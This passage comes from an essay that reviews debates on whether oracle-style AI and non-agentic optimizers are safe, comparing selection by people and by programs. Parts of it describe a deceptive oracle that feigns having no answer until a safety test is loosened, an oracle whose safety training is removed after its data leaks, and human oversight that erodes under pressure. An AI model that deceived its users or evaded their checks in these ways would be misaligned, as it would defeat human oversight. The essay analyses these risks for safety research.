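One commenter objected that Veedrac treats agency and optimization as independent, which the commenter thought was wrong under any reasonable definition of the two. An agent pursues a goal through many different situations, and strong optimization over actions in the world seems to require much the same thing. On this view, "optimality without agency" sounds plausible only because the post never defines either word precisely.

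Elsewhere in the discussion, Veedrac made a more modest claim, that agency is mainly a way of using power and not a source of it. A dog is an agent but isn't very dangerous. A strongly optimized plan can be dangerous without being an agent, because it needs only someone or something simple to carry it out. The post itself concedes that without an agent "it is easier to abstain" from optimizing the wrong things, which is much of what Karnofsky wanted.

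Another commenter doubted that strongly optimized outputs are usually dangerous, since measuring a piece of wood to atomic precision takes extraordinary capabilities but produces only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the number is harmless because it belongs to a very narrow domain. In Veedrac's view, a program that would get the measurement made if someone ran it could do far more harm, and so could a baseball optimized for speed without limit.

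The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know what the choice is about. The manager could apply up to 20 bits of selection over ten rounds of choosing among four typefaces for her report's cover, without putting anyone at risk. With the same amount of selection, she could instead find the plan to switch off the factory's safety systems.

### Rare dangers and ordinary omissions

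If dangerous answers are rare, a user can try to exclude them with a random test. *How to safely use an optimizer* considers an oracle that searches well but may have goals of its own. The user asks for any answer that is good enough and also passes the test, for example by producing a particular number when she feeds its text into a randomly chosen formula. Suppose a billion answers are good enough, a thousand of those are dangerous, and one in a million passes the test. About a thousand answers would pass, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is about 0.1%.

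The post warns against loosening the test and asking again when the oracle finds no answer, because a deceptive oracle could pretend to find nothing until the test is loose enough to admit the answer it wants. A non-searching oracle can't do this deliberately, because it doesn't compare answers. But a user who drops one safety condition after another until she gets an attractive plan can do similar damage even if the oracle doesn't deceive her.

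A long comment under the post argues that the greater risk comes from what a harmless-looking answer leaves out. In its example, a researcher asks a neutral oracle for a plan to cure cancer. He asks dozens of times and reads every plan closely. None contains anything suspicious, so he runs one. But none of the plans said to change the default password on a database, so strangers copy the database's contents, including the oracle itself, and remove the oracle's safety training. The oracle had no reason to consider passwords, which have nothing to do with curing cancer.

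Asking again doesn't help here because every answer has the same gap. The poster replied that the researcher could avoid this particular leak by keeping the oracle's computer offline, and that careless humans are easier to defend against than a superintelligent adversary. The commenter wasn't reassured, since people had connected language models to the internet anyway.

The commenter also argued that a malicious oracle would need only one bit, the choice between two respectable databases, one of which is easier to break into. Other participants pointed out that the post's scheme would not give it that choice. The oracle can choose between the last two answers, but those were determined by chance and probably don't differ in the one respect that matters to it. A person's picks are somewhere in between, because the drafts are also produced by chance, but the manager can ask for exactly the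 change she wants in the next round.

### What a person in the loop adds

Steve Byrnes defended oracles on different grounds in the 2019 post he has since partly disowned. He assumed that someone had already built a safe, honest oracle, and asked whether society could stop there. He thought that every kind of safe AI would leave people tempted to build something stronger and less safe, so they would eventually have to agree on a limit. Oracles seemed to him a good place to set it. A rogue employee could turn a cautious agent into a reckless one by deleting the code that asks for permission, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though he admitted he didn't know how much more.

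Automating the search around a language model seems to take very little, since Veedrac's script is only a few lines long. A working version would need more, but open-source systems such as OpenEvolve already supply the loop. Byrnes's rule that an AI may only display output is easier to defend, but it does not cover what the user does next. One commenter replied that people can formally stay involved yet make little practical difference.

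*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific design called "Scientist AI". It has two parts, one that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is designed to be accurate and to have no goals in the world. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election prediction that changes the result, it can answer as if it did not exist or could not affect anything. The training objective has a single best solution, so the researchers expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate.

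The executive summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a user can undo the safety benefit of a system that does not search for itself by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. The paper treats this as misuse and proposes to prevent it with technical safeguards, security around the system and laws. But a factory manager with no bad intentions would be doing much the same if she tried a cost cut, told the chatbot how the factory responded and asked for the next step.

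One critic on the forum thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The critic's example was a program that rates chess moves, which is a classifier but becomes a player as soon as someone makes the move it rates highest. In reply, another participant suggested a spectrum, on which a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over a long time and gives it rapid feedback. A system trained on a company's share price over several years would be at one end, and a system whose training depends only on its outputs, never on their consequences, would be at the other.

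### Does it matter whether the oracle writes the plan or sits in a loop?

A related exchange on the forum was about a stronger claim, that an oracle is either useless or as much of an agent as any other system, because people act on its answers. The defender of oracles replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose outputs that will bring about a result even if people try to prevent it. If people plan to respond differently, the agent changes its output. An oracle chooses its answer by something like truth, so the answer stays the same whatever people intend to do with it.

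The defender agreed that people can get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans or by connecting it to the world in an automatic loop (a scaffold). He thought the loop could easily become dangerous and a written plan was much less worrying, but did not give his reasons there. The other participant found this plausible but was less certain.

A person with an oracle may be less dangerous partly because a written plan can't respond to resistance. If the safety department objects to step three, the plan fails, whereas an automatic loop can observe the objection and keep trying other approaches. The user can also do this by hand, so the difference depends on how she uses the plan.

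When the manager asks for ten plans at once, the chatbot's drafts don't depend on how she or the board will react. Once she asks for a version that looks less risky to the board, they start to depend on those reactions. She is then choosing plans for their ability to get past people who might stop them, which is what makes agents worrying. The board is dealing with something more like an agent than what the manager deals with, with her goals and the chatbot's fluency. She can still change her mind, but the directors see only the plan she brings them.

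### Why the loop tends to become automatic

Byrnes and Bengio both want people to stay in the process. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people out. He uses Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

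The same calculation is even less favourable to the manager. Suppose the chatbot writes a plan in ten seconds and she takes two minutes to judge it. A chatbot that answered instantly would save 8% of her time, but a program that judged instantly in her place would get through 13 times as many plans. As Gwern points out, a replacement can be worth having for its speed or cost even if its judgement is worse.

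He also thinks the remaining supervisors do less than they appear to. The US Air Force has had trouble hiring enough people to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that operational pressure is leading some of them to approve decisions without scrutiny. Drivers who follow GPS directions lose the skill they would need to notice a bad route. Yudkowsky made the related point, in his reply to Karnofsky, that most software never asks for approval because consulting a person is usually more trouble than it is worth. A car, for example, doesn't ask the driver before it changes the fuel mixture.

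More recent writers describe the same pressure in language models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make their models act more like agents because customers want it, and that training models to be effective also tends to make them more like agents. *llms as a planning overhang* adds that people who develop good planners without agency give later agents a head start, since an agent can use the planner.

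The argument is strongest where a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and automatic loops came to those fields early. A firm that automated the manager's loop would have to fix a criterion in advance, and it would lose the person most likely to notice if that criterion was wrong.

### A person and a program compared

The manager could examine 240 plans in an eight-hour day by reading one every two minutes. A program that ran a thousand copies of the chatbot, each taking ten seconds per plan, could draw a million in under three hours. The table assumes that plan quality follows a normal curve and that the judge is perfect.

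| | Person, one batch in a day | Person, ten rounds of four | Program, one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans examined | 240 | 40, in about 80 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| Most that picking can multiply a plan's chance | 240 times (7.9 bits) | 1.05 million times (20 bits) | 1 million times (20 bits) |
| Expected gain in standard deviations | 2.8 | 1.8 to 10.3, depending on how the rounds add up | 4.9 |
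| Cap for a one-in-a-billion plan | 1 in 4.2 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The program examines more than 4,000 times as many plans as the person does in a day, but its gain is less than twice as large. With the spread of savings from the earlier examples, her best plan would save 6.8% and the program's would save 8.9%. The difference is much larger for rare plans. If a flaw that makes a plan look best occurs once in 100,000 replies, she would pick a plan with that flaw on 0.24% of days, while the program would almost certainly pick one. Reading fewer plans gives her little protection against common flaws, such as the trap in one plan out of a hundred, which she would pick 91% of the time after reading 240.

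A person can narrow the gap by hill-climbing by hand. By choosing among four drafts ten times, she can reach the same ceiling in a morning, about 20 bits, as a program that picks once from a million. Whether she gets near it depends on her favouring the same direction in every round, as the arithmetic on extreme plans showed. But a program can work in rounds too. If it splits its million draws into ten rounds of 100,000, each round can gain about 4.4 standard deviations compared with her 1.03, and the ceiling rises to 166 bits. People tire after 10 or 20 rounds, so the program's advantage grows in longer sessions.

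The program applies one criterion to every plan, while a person's goals drift. If the manager pushes towards lower costs in eight rounds and back towards caution in two, and the steps are equally large, her net progress towards lower costs is six steps. This drift is a loss if the criterion was right, but if it was wrong, her two cautious rounds may be the ones that remove the loophole.

She can also stop whenever she chooses, while a program stops when it reaches a limit that someone set. The developer in the paperclip story was safe because he read the script and moved on to something else. However, people tend to stop when an answer looks good, so this freedom doesn't help them recognise when an answer looks better than it is. Fatigue may protect them more reliably than judgement, because it ends the session even when the drafts still seem to be improving.

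The last difference is who carries out the plan. Switching off a factory's safety systems takes engineers, and engineers can refuse. If a plan needs five people who decide independently, and each has an even chance of refusing, it goes through about 3% of the time. This protects only against steps that look wrong to the people asked to take them. It doesn't stop a plan that omits second-year repairs, because nobody has to do anything objectionable. The protection nearly disappears when the answer is a program, because running the code carries out the plan, and a person who runs it without reading it adds no judgement.

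### A million users at once

A popular chatbot may answer a million people's requests for a cost plan in a short time, which is as many draws as the program made. If each person keeps the first reply, there is no selection, and each firm gets a typical plan. If each person picks the best of four replies, each plan has gone through up to two bits of selection. These don't add up to two million bits, because no user's choice affects what another user receives.

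Separate users are collectively exposed to rare replies. Suppose one reply in a million contains a dangerous plan that looks better than all the others. If a million firms each draw one reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one receives the plan, and on average one does. If the firms instead post their plans on a website and all adopt the top-rated one, the chance that the dangerous plan appears is still 63%, but when it does, all million firms adopt it, so the average rises from one firm to about 630,000. Sharing turns a million single draws into one search with up to 20 bits of selection.

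Most real cases fall between these extremes. Picbreeder pooled its users' choices, but their tastes conflicted, so the search went in many directions at once. A trade magazine that prints the year's most successful cost plans would pool results more slowly and judge the plans partly by what happened, which is a better criterion than how they looked. Competition may have a similar effect without anyone comparing plans, if the firms that save the most grow and others copy them.

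The developer can also pool users' selections. If it records which replies users keep and trains the next model on those choices, a million small selections combine to change the base distribution. The next user's first reply then reflects those selections, even if she never regenerates it, and a flaw that most users overlooked will come up more often for everyone.

People who act on similar answers can also affect each other without any selection. Gwern's example is navigation apps, whose users have no reason to look at one another's routes. The app gives each driver a route that is good for one car, but when thousands follow the same advice, traffic in an area can slow down for everybody. If a million firms each accept the chatbot's usual plan and postpone maintenance in the same year, repair companies may be unable to cope when the machines start to fail.
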